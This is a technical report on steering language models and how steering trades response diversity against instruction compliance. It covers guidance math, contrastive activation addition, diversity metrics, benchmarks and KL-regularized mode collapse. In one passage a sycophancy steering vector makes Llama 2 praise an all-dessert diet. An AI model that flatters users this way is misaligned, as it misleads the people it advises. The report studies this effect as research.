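# Response diversity and instruction compliance in steered language models

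## What steering, diversity and compliance mean

Steering a language model means deliberately changing its behavior, whether by adding an instruction, editing its internal state or weights, adjusting word selection as it generates text, or training it further. Response diversity is how much the model's replies differ from one another, and compliance is how well they do what someone wanted. Most users want both, but increasing one often reduces the other.

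When asked ten times for a summer trip destination in the US, in a fresh conversation each time, a chat model tends to name the same place repeatedly. The raw model from which it was developed gives more varied destinations, but many of its replies are poor answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. In the paper's comparison of two versions of one model, ten replies per prompt contained about eight distinct meanings from the raw version and fewer than three from the chat version, but a separate scoring model rated the chat version's replies far higher.

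### Where variety comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

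Ten runs on one prompt can give ten different replies, and how much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. If the model puts a probability of 0.95 on the token "Grand" at the point where it names a place, all ten runs will produce "Grand" about 60% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, that happens about six times in a million.

Temperature is the setting usually used to adjust response diversity. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the lead of the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shrinks it. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, whether they are sensible or nonsense. Wang and colleagues add that it mostly changes the phrasing, not the meaning.

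The raw model in the travel example is a base model, which has only been through pretraining. In this first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour replies that people or a model acting in their place preferred. In reinforcement learning, it learns from scores on its own attempts. A base model that has gone through post-training for helpfulness, safety and instruction following is called an aligned model.

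A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers revises that list in sequence, and the last layer produces the next-token probabilities. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are the model's activations. Changing them at a middle layer affects the later layers and therefore the words the model produces.

### Five ways to steer

- Prompting adds an instruction or some examples to the input and leaves the model as it is.
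- Activation steering changes the activations while the model generates text, usually by adding a vector, and stops as soon as the operator switches it off.
- A weight edit alters the model's parameters directly, for instance by adding a "task vector", the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's.
- Decoding guidance adjusts the next-token probabilities just before the draw.
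- Training adjusts the weights through further examples or rewards, either all of them or, in the cheaper method called LoRA, a small added set.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these methods with a landscape metaphor, in which fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and an activation edit deflects the path. The paper uses "steering" only for activation edits. The wider sense is more useful for studying diversity, because a prompt or a training run can narrow a model's replies just as a vector can. In that sense, post-training is also steering, on a large scale. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) already compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same tests.

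Decoding guidance needs a little more explanation, because its best-known form makes the strength of an instruction into a number. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for every token, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates or weakens the difference between the two predictions. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on graded control of instructions, uses the request "How do vaccines work?" with the instruction "Keep it short". The guided probability of each token is

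p_α ∝ (p without the instruction)^(1−α) × (p with the instruction)^α

where α is the steering strength. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the instruction, and a value above 1 strengthens it beyond what the prompt alone achieves. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, equally likely without the instruction, and the instruction shifts the split to 80–20. At α = 0.5 the split is about 67–33. At α = 2 it is about 94–6. There is a ceiling to this in practice: *DIAL* reports that coherence degrades beyond α = 2.

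### Activation steering, step by step

The method grew out of *Activation Addition*, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced. This technique takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the activations of one from those of the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continues some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with "you are a liar", while the steered model wrote "you are the best person in my life".

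A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate of the steering direction, because the two prompts differ in more than the trait of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Their procedure, contrastive activation addition, works as follows.

1. Write N contrast pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
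2. Run both through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Call them hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for pair i.
3. Average the differences to get the steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the behaviour:

   v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

4. While the model writes its reply, replace the activations h at that layer with h + λv, and do so again at every generated token.

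The question is worded identically within a pair, so the subtraction removes most of the information about its topic from the activations. Ideally, the averaged difference then represents the behaviour. The steering strength λ pushes the model towards the behaviour when positive and away from it when negative. In one demonstration, the user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. With a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and λ = 2, Llama 2 replied that this was a great idea. At λ = −2, it warned about sugar and fat. Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger steering strengths made the text worse, so they kept λ within a modest range.

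The same λ can give a much harder push with one vector than with another, because one may be several times as long. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, therefore tested a variant that first scales v to length 1, so that λ alone sets the size of the push. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), recipes also vary in other ways, mainly in how many contrast examples they use and where in the model they read the activations.

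Steering assumes that a model represents a trait as roughly a straight line in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues argue that rough, local linearity is enough for steering to work. They also warn that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so a push meant to change one can change others. The basic method also applies the same push whatever the user has asked for.

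### Expressing the trait and doing what the user asked

Researchers often use pirate speech as a harmless trait to experiment with. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of defensive training methods, includes an instruction under which "nautical metaphors and pirate exclamations take priority over conventional phrasing". A model steered this way might answer the request "Explain the tides in at most 50 words" with 120 words about the moon, full of "arr" and "matey". This reply has high target adherence, which is how strongly a reply shows the trait or instruction that the steering aims at. But it exceeds the word limit, so it has low request compliance, which is how well a reply does what the user asked, including any explicit constraints. A plain explanation in 45 words would have low target adherence and high request compliance.

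A reader told that a method "improves compliance" needs to know whether it improved compliance with the trait or with the request. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a widely used steering benchmark, has a judge model rate the two separately, along with fluency. *Steerable by Design* (2026) adopts the same ratings, but counts only the trait rating as success at steering and uses the other two to measure harmful side effects. The request rating in *AxBench* is still coarse because it measures only whether the reply relates to the request. The overlong pirate reply would probably pass, since it did talk about tides. Detecting the broken word limit requires a test with constraints that a program can check, and Yang and colleagues report both kinds of score.

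The two are harder to separate when the steering target is part of the request. A user who writes "Keep it short" has asked for both brevity and an explanation of vaccines, and steering strongly toward brevity can ruin the explanation. In the illustration from *DIAL*, the replies shrink to as little as "Immune training". *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses "oversteering" for gains in instruction following that make the model worse at the task.

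The target and the request can also conflict by design. *DIAL* gives another example, in which a company steers its assistant with "Do not give investment advice" and a user asks whether to buy a stock. The better the model adheres to the target, the less it does what the user asked, as the company intends. Lower request compliance is worse for the user in every such case, but it is not always a malfunction.

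### What counts as diverse

In this report, unless a study specifies otherwise, response diversity means how much a group of replies varies when each is sampled independently from the same prompt. This is the definition Wang and colleagues use. The travel example concerns this kind of diversity, which matters to anyone who repeats a prompt hoping for a new idea.

"Diversity" can also mean the variety of words within a single reply, or variety across replies to different prompts. The latter falls when a model answers questions about cooking and tax in the same stock phrases. Deshpande and colleagues measured both, generating one reply to each of 100 prompts at every setting they tried. Their results are good evidence about whether a steered data set becomes monotonous, but weaker evidence about what one user would get from asking the same thing ten times.

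One of these quantities can be high while another is low. An aligned model might answer every request for a destination with the same list of the Grand Canyon, Yosemite and the coast of Maine. Each reply would then contain varied suggestions, but every sample would be the same. Similarly, a program that compares vocabulary would rate ten differently worded recommendations of the Grand Canyon as diverse, even though they give someone planning a holiday only one option.

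Replies that break the request often differ widely from one another, so they can raise a model's diversity score. Suppose a base model is asked to suggest a place in the US and gives ten replies with eight distinct meanings, but five of the replies never name a place in the US. At most five usable suggestions remain. Diversity among compliant replies is measured after removing the replies that break the request. It is the fairer basis for comparing models that follow instructions to different degrees, although many studies report only the diversity of all replies.

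### The trade-off runs in both directions

Sometimes steering aims at adherence and narrows the replies as a side effect. Deshpande and colleagues steered two models towards four unwanted traits, such as toxicity and sycophancy, and found that diversity fell as λ rose. Post-training has tended to have a similar effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the base models were on average the most varied and the fully trained ones the least, while quality went up. However, in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), steering models that were writing text in low-resource languages generally increased diversity when the prompt contained no examples. The vectors targeted text quality and the language itself, so the choice of target may well matter.

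At other times, operators want more varied replies, and compliance loosens. They can raise the temperature, set α below 1, or go back to the base model. Each restores some probability to replies that an instruction or post-training had made less likely, including both good alternatives and non-answers. Activation steering can also increase variety, though researchers have rarely designed it for that. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) describes existing techniques as "designed for convergence, not divergence" and repurposes them for exploration.

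How much diversity a system must lose to gain compliance, or the reverse, depends on where it starts. The Pareto frontier is the set of settings at which neither can rise without the other falling. A badly tuned system sits short of the frontier and can gain on both at once. So even a steep fall in diversity under one method does not show that every method must lose as much. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about single models, and propose switching between a base and an aligned model mid-reply to get a better trade-off curve than either offers alone.

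Some requests require variety. If a user writes "Give me ten different names for a café" and gets ten near-synonyms, the reply does not comply, even if any one of the names would do. Within a single reply, the model has access to the names it has already written. If a program instead sends "Give me a name for a café" ten times in separate conversations, each reply can comply perfectly and all ten can still give the same name, because no conversation has access to the others.

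## How diversity and compliance are measured

Researchers can score compliance one reply at a time, but to measure diversity they have to compare replies with each other. This requires a rule for when two replies count as different. Some measures compare meaning and others compare wording, so the same set of replies can count as diverse under one kind of measure and not under the other.

### Counting distinct answers

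The most direct way to measure diversity is to sort replies into groups with equivalent content and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this in *NoveltyBench* for 1,100 prompts that have many good answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled k = 10 replies per prompt and reported the number of groups among them, distinct_k.

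Two replies belong to the same group unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore belong to the same group. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. A program then uses the classifier to compare each reply in turn with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

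The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the 100 remaining pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix. Its mistakes matter most when a model repeats itself. If it wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, independently each time, ten equivalent replies would form about two groups on average instead of one. The classifier presumably makes fewer mistakes on near-copies, but a small gap between two low counts is still weak evidence of a difference in diversity.

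The count also doesn't reflect how often each answer appears. If eight replies name the Grand Canyon, one names Yosemite and one names Maine, they make three groups, the same number as a more even split among those places. Zhang and colleagues print five replies in which GPT-4o, asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These include four distinct answers, but a fair die would land on 13 or higher five times in a row only about 1% of the time.

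### Distances and effective numbers

Other measures treat difference as a matter of degree. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean pairwise embedding distance of n replies is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where eᵢ is the embedding of reply i, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. D estimates the quantity that Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define as diversity: the expected dissimilarity of two independent replies to the same prompt. They keep it apart from novelty, which is how far a reply lies from the nearest of a set of reference replies. A model can vary a great deal among conventional answers.

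The average distance between answers does not show whether they form a few clusters or are spread evenly. Suppose one model gives five copies each of two unrelated answers, with a cosine of 0 between them, and another gives ten different answers with a cosine of 4/9 between every pair. The mean pairwise distance is 0.56 for both models.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that separates these cases. It starts from an n × n table K of the similarities between every two replies, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a table whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ (unrelated to the steering strength λ) are never negative and sum to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the group that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

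Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all replies are identical, to n, the number of replies, when all are completely dissimilar. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes it as an effective number of unique elements. The model with two repeated answers scores 2, and the model with ten loosely related answers scores 6. The score also depends on how often each answer appears. If the three places in the Grand Canyon example are treated as completely dissimilar, the Vendi score is 1.9, while a plain count gives 3.

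Errors in the similarity function carry over to both measures. For example, two replies that give opposite advice may have very similar embeddings if they differ only by a "not". Neither measure accounts for the quality of the replies, so *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality score for each item.

### Measures of wording

Lexical measures take less computation and need no second model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in all the replies by the total number. "Visit the park and visit the beach" has seven words, five of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.71. The ratio falls as text gets longer, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from equally many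 random draws from the vocabulary. Self-BLEU measures how much each reply overlaps with the others, so a lower value means more diversity.

Researchers can also measure diversity by putting all the replies into one file, compressing it with a program such as gzip, and dividing the original size by the compressed size. If 20 kilobytes shrink to 5, the compression ratio is 4. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The measure is good for detecting stock phrases and templates, but it cannot distinguish repetition across replies from repetition within one reply.

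MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", measures how varied the words are within one reply. A program reads the reply and tracks the ratio of different words to total words. Whenever the ratio falls to 0.72, it closes a segment and starts again. MTLD is the average segment length, so a 200-word reply with four segments scores 50. The program does this forwards and backwards and averages the two results. Because MTLD scores each reply separately, ten identical copies of a richly worded reply would all get the same high score.

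None of these measures can detect a paraphrase. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a model trained to reason used more varied words than the base model on story prompts but told more similar stories. EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the trained model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Checking constraints by program

IFEval is the standard test of explicit constraints. It contains 541 prompts with instructions about format, wording or language that a program can check, such as a request to answer in JSON, a structured data format. *DIAL* uses its usual headline figure, prompt-level strict accuracy:

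accuracy = (prompts whose reply satisfies every instruction) / (all prompts)

A reply that satisfies two of three instructions scores zero. If a model satisfies each instruction 90% of the time, independently, it passes about 73% of prompts with three instructions. "Strict" means that the program checks the reply exactly as written. A looser version ignores some surrounding text, such as an introductory line.

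Automatic checks are consistent and do not depend on a judge's taste, but they pass a well-formed JSON file even if its content is nonsense. Some instructions are also easy to satisfy by accident. In *DIAL*, six models that never received the instructions passed the checks on between 8.5% and 10% of the prompts, so the practical minimum for a compliance score is above zero.

The meaning of an IFEval score depends on the steering target. If a vector steers a model towards pirate speech, the score measures request compliance, because IFEval's constraints are unrelated to pirate speech. *DIAL* steers the model towards the constraints themselves, so the score measures target adherence.

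### Scores from judges and reward models

No program can check whether a reply sounds like a pirate, so researchers ask another language model. The three *AxBench* ratings, for the steering target (the "concept"), the request and fluency, are each 0, 1 or 2, and Wu and colleagues take their harmonic mean as the overall score. Yang and colleagues write it as

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C is the concept score, I the request score and F the fluency score, with O = 0 if any of them is 0.

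A strongly steered reply might be fluent pirate talk that ignores the request, scoring 2 for concept, 0 for following the request and 2 for fluency. A milder reply might score 1, 1 and 2. Both have a plain average of 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0 for the first and 1.2 for the second. With a plain average, a method could make up for ignoring the request by expressing the concept more strongly.

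The overall score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across replies. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests steering towards broad concepts such as animals or countries. With prompting alone, the replies of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 0.67 for concept, 2.00 for fluency and 1.65 for the request. These figures have a plain average of 1.44 and a harmonic mean of 1.15, but the reported overall score is 0.61. This is probably because the harmonic mean is calculated for each reply before averaging, so each reply that omits the concept counts as zero.

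Diversity is a property of a group of replies, so a formula that scores single replies cannot include it directly. Appapogu and colleagues add it at the group level. When the target is animals, for example, a language model extracts every animal the replies mention and its category, such as mammal or bird. The diversity score is the entropy of the animals plus the entropy of the categories, each scaled from 0 to 1, so it is highest when mentions are spread evenly over many animals and categories. A reply that mentions no animals adds nothing, so irrelevant variety does not raise the score. However, this also means that the diversity score partly measures target adherence, and the two scores correlate in their results.

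A reward model, which has learned from human preferences to predict how much people would like a reply, gives a single number instead of three. Zhang and colleagues convert such scores to a scale from 1 to 10 and combine them with novelty:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of reply i, and newᵢ is 1 if no earlier reply is equivalent to it and 0 otherwise. The constant p = 0.8 is the assumed chance that the user asks for another reply, so later replies count for less. Ten equivalent replies of perfect quality score 2.2 out of 10. Varied replies can also score low if their quality is poor. Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.7 distinct replies out of ten and scored 2.8, while Gemma-2-2B gave 5.7 and scored 4.6.

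A reward score reflects accuracy, style and tone as well as compliance with the request, so a drop after steering does not by itself show whether the model broke a constraint or only wrote less pleasantly.

### When failures look like variety

The following numbers are invented. A user sends the request "Name one place in the US for a summer trip, in at most ten words" ten times, before and after an operator steers the model towards pirate speech.

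Before steering, five replies name the Grand Canyon, three Yosemite and one Maine, all within the limit. The tenth recommends Hawaii but exceeds the limit at forty words. After steering, four replies name the Grand Canyon and one the Outer Banks. Of the other five, one recommends Tortuga, which is not in the US, and the rest are a sea shanty, a question about the user's ship, a list of six ports, and a long string of "arr".

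| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, all replies | 4 | 7 |
| Pairs of replies that differ, all replies | 71% | 87% |
| Pass rate | 90% | 50% |
| Distinct answers, compliant replies only | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs that differ, compliant replies only | 64% | 40% |

Raw diversity rose by both measures because the failures had little in common, but the user had fewer places to choose from. Chen and colleagues guard against the same problem in their search for prompts that produce varied replies by first requiring each candidate prompt to reach a minimum quality.

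About half of the drop from three distinct compliant answers to two comes from having fewer compliant replies. There were nine compliant replies before steering and five afterwards, and a smaller sample tends to contain fewer distinct answers. Five replies drawn at random from the original nine would contain 2.5 distinct answers on average. The rest of the drop comes from greater repetition among the compliant replies. For a user who will make exactly ten requests, the full drop from three to two is still what matters. A researcher who wants to know whether the compliant replies have become more alike should compare equal numbers of them, or use the share of differing pairs, which does not shrink systematically with sample size.

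*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applies this kind of filter to tasks with checkable answers, computing the embedding distance once over all replies and once over only the correct ones. The distance between correct replies can be computed only for prompts with at least two of them. If steering makes a model fail the hard prompts almost every time, those prompts drop out, and the comparison may rest on easy ones.

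### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

A steering method's diversity and compliance scores change with its strength, so comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that method A at three strengths gives 8 distinct answers at a 40% pass rate, 5 at 70%, and 3 at 90%, while method B gives 6 at 60%, 4 at 85%, and 2 at 88%. B's last setting is off the Pareto frontier because A's last setting gives more distinct answers and a higher pass rate. The other five settings are on the frontier. Someone who tested only A's first setting and B's second would conclude that A is the diverse method and B the compliant one, although either method can be tuned toward diversity or compliance.

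Wang and colleagues summarise such curves with two indicators when evaluating BACo, their method of switching between a base and an aligned model. They first rescale each plot to a unit square. The quality axis runs from the base model's score to the aligned model's, both at temperature 1, and the diversity axis runs from the aligned model's score to the theoretical maximum. They discard points outside the square.

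Coverage is the area under a method's curve, from 0 to 1. A method that performs well over a wide range of settings has high coverage, even if it is never the best at any of them. Dominance is one method's share of the joint frontier built from all the methods. Each frontier point accounts for the part of the diversity axis up to the midpoints between it and its neighbours. If A supplies the frontier points at diversity 0.2 and 0.8 and B supplies one at 0.4, the boundaries fall at 0.3 and 0.6, and each method's share is half of the range. Wang and colleagues repeat this on the quality axis, take the harmonic mean of the two shares, and average the results over every pairing of 11 diversity measures with 2 quality measures.

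A method's dominance depends on which other methods it is compared with. Adding a close variant splits the method's share between the two, so a low figure does not necessarily mean the method is poor.

For steering towards a trait, Yang and colleagues instead plot target adherence against the average loss on eleven side-effect measures, relative to the same model without steering. When a benchmark needs a single steering strength per method, researchers should choose it without using the test data. Wu and colleagues choose the best strength on half of the requests and report results on the other half. Yang and colleagues choose it on the full set for some of their comparisons, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

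### What else can move the numbers

Reply length is the most common confounder. Steering that makes replies wordier lowers Distinct-n even if the ideas stay the same, and longer replies are more likely to exceed a word limit. The *AxBench* protocol stops every reply at 128 tokens, which makes lengths comparable but can cut off a good answer. Models that reason before answering pose a related problem, because their reasoning may vary while their answers do not. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* removes the reasoning and measures only the final answers.

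A high temperature can inflate lexical diversity scores. Wang and colleagues found that their aligned model supplied a large part of the lexical frontier, and traced this to high temperatures at which it produced long, poor text. Studies also use different default temperatures. Zhang and colleagues sample at temperature 1, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses 0.6 for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1, so the two studies' scores are not comparable, even on measures they share.

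A count of distinct answers cannot exceed the number of samples, and it depends on that number even when it is below the limit. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time, ten samples will contain about two distinct answers on average, and a hundred samples will contain about seven.

Judges tend to give higher scores to long, neatly formatted replies, and perhaps to prose like their own. That would matter if the judge also wrote the examples that a steering method learned from. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the examples and GPT-4o-mini to score the results. *DIAL* takes the median of three judges' scores for some of its comparisons. Scores on the same 0 to 2 scale are still hard to compare across papers, because *Steerable by Design* and *MAxBench* each use yet another judge.

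Human ratings can differ sharply from automatic scores. Wang and colleagues compared replies from BACo and the aligned model that had similar reward model scores, 5.85 and 5.93 respectively. Human raters gave BACo 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model 2.83. Human judgments of diversity are imperfect too, since the raters' agreement on which group of replies was more varied was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

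Finally, a study may report variety across prompts as if it were variety for one prompt. A model that gives one fixed reply to each of 100 different questions has zero response diversity for any single question, but its 100 replies will be far apart in embedding space, mostly because the questions are.

Replies to the same user prompt may be generated under different settings. Chen and colleagues draw a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) for each reply. In *MAxBench*, the 30 replies to a prompt come from 30 different points in activation space. Both designs measure the range of replies that a set of interventions can produce, which may be much wider than the range a user would get by repeating a request under one setting.

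## Theory: why stronger adherence usually narrows the replies

An instruction makes some replies more likely and others less likely. When it favours replies that were already likely, the model's samples become more alike, and a stronger instruction makes them even more alike. Classifier-free guidance is the easiest case to work through because one number sets the strength. Most of the algebra also applies to training, and some of it to steering vectors.

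### Guidance as reweighting

Let p_base be the next-token probabilities without the instruction, and p_prompted those with it. The guidance formula, p_α ∝ p_base^(1−α) × p_prompted^α, is equivalent to

p_α ∝ p_base × exp(α s), where s = log(p_prompted / p_base)

Every token has its own s, which is positive if the instruction makes that token more likely. By Bayes' rule, a token with a high s is also evidence that the instruction was in the prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) used this interpretation in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, when they brought the method from image generators to language models. The mean of s over the tokens the model might draw is therefore a stand-in for target adherence, but only a rough one, because the model may misinterpret the instruction.

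Differentiating p_α with respect to α gives

dp_α/dα = p_α × (s − mean s)

so a token gains probability only while its s is above the current mean. Multiplying by s and summing over all tokens gives the rate at which mean s changes:

d(mean s)/dα = Var(s)

A variance is never negative, so stronger guidance never lowers mean s. The spread of the distribution is its entropy, H = −Σ p log p. The same steps, with −log p_α in place of s, give

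dH/dα = −Cov(log p_α, s)

The covariance is positive when the instruction mainly favours likely tokens, and entropy then falls as α rises. If the instruction mainly favours unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

A rise cannot last, however. Since log p_α equals log p_base + α s minus a constant, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(log p_α, s) = Cov(log p_base, s) + α Var(s)

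The first part can have either sign. The second is never negative when α is positive, and it outweighs the first once α is large enough, because by then guidance has made the favoured tokens likely.

Suppose there are four possible next tokens, A to D. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 without the instruction, and 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 with it. The table gives entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of options, as in the Vendi score.

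| α | A, B, C, D | Mean s | Entropy | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.35 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.32, 0.36, 0.21, 0.11 | −0.19 | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.79, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 2.0 |

The instruction moves probability from A, the most likely token, to B. At first this makes the two more equally likely, so entropy rises slightly along with adherence. By about α = 0.4, entropy is back where it started, and it keeps falling as B becomes more likely.

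When p_base is uniform, guidance is equivalent to lowering the temperature. The formula reduces to p_prompted^α, which is sampling at a temperature of 1/α, so entropy falls as soon as α rises above 1. With any other p_base, guidance can also change which tokens rank highest, which changing the temperature never does. Sanchez and colleagues found that, on 32,902 prompts, guidance lowered the mean next-token entropy of Falcon-7B, a base model, from 5.4 to 4.7 and partly reordered its top tokens.

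Narrower replies are a disadvantage when a user can try many times. Sanchez and colleagues gave a small code-writing model 164 programming tasks. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 increased the share of tasks it solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but reduced the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%.

All of this is exact for one token, given the text so far, but only approximate for whole replies, because the software rescales the probabilities at every token without accounting for how well the rest of the reply could follow the instruction.

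Outcomes differ more from the formula in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly, in which the unprompted distribution is a single bell curve and the prompted one is a set of clusters at equal distances from the curve's centre. Stronger guidance pushes the clusters outwards, which exaggerates their features. It also draws samples towards the one output that the model would produce from a starting noise of zero. They derive a limit on this second effect, so the collapse is only partial. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, found the usual trade-off in a diffusion model that paraphrases questions. Guidance above 1 improved quality and reduced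 diversity, but at high strengths quality dropped too.

### Training towards a reward

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward r minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, p_ref, which is normally the model that training started from:

maximise (mean r) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean of log(p / p_ref) over the trained model's replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much it counts. The whole expression equals a constant minus β × KL(p ‖ p*), where

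p* ∝ p_ref × exp(r/β)

It is therefore highest when p = p*. The formula for p* is the guidance formula applied to whole replies, with the reward in place of s and 1/β in place of α. Reducing β raises the mean reward, and it narrows the replies whenever those with higher rewards are already more likely.

The effect is easiest to see by comparing two replies. Their odds under the optimum are

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

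Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 1, the higher-reward reply is 1.1 times as likely as the other. This ratio rises to 2.7 at β = 0.1, about 22,000 at β = 0.01, and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. A mode is a cluster of likely replies, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few. They argue that under common settings the objective's optimum has only one mode, so a model that has lost its variety may have been trained exactly as specified. More computing power or better optimisation would not bring the variety back. The paper's 2026 version extends the conclusion to any algorithm that optimises this objective.

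In one of their examples, two good replies have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model is about seven times as likely to produce the first as the second. The two are equally likely under the optimum only at β ≈ 0.13. At β = 0.01, the second is ten billion times as likely as the first. So when rewards differ, β mostly determines which reply dominates, and only a narrow range of values leaves both with a substantial probability.

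If two replies earn the same reward, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the exponential term is 1 and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another in the reference model, it remains 15 times as likely at every β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model producing a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the starting model. This is a greater loss of diversity than the formula predicts. The optimum keeps the starting model's odds, so no run should have ended on 2 alone. Something in the training must have added to the collapse, and one likely cause is that ordinary gradient steps reinforce whichever correct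 answer the model happens to sample more often.

### The target or the route

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for p* to argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse, since exp(r/β) is never zero and every reply therefore keeps some probability. Every reply does keep some probability, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. KL(p ‖ p*) penalises a model heavily for producing replies that p* makes very unlikely, but much less for missing some that p* makes likely. A model that cannot match p* exactly may therefore concentrate on one cluster of likely replies. The paper proposes approximating the reverse divergence, KL(p* ‖ p), instead. GX-Chen and colleagues had argued the year before that a sufficiently flexible model can get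 close to p* with either divergence, and that p* is itself often concentrated. Both arguments could be right about real training runs, which stop before reaching the optimum.

Reversing the penalty to KL(p_ref ‖ p) softens the collapse but does not remove it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under this penalty, if the best strategy earns at least Δ more than every other, the others have a combined probability of at most β/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is 1%, far more than 10⁻⁴³, but a user who draws ten samples would still have at most a 10% chance of seeing any other strategy.

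*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward term. Mean reward is highest when all the probability is on the best outcome, and the KL penalty only limits this concentration. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

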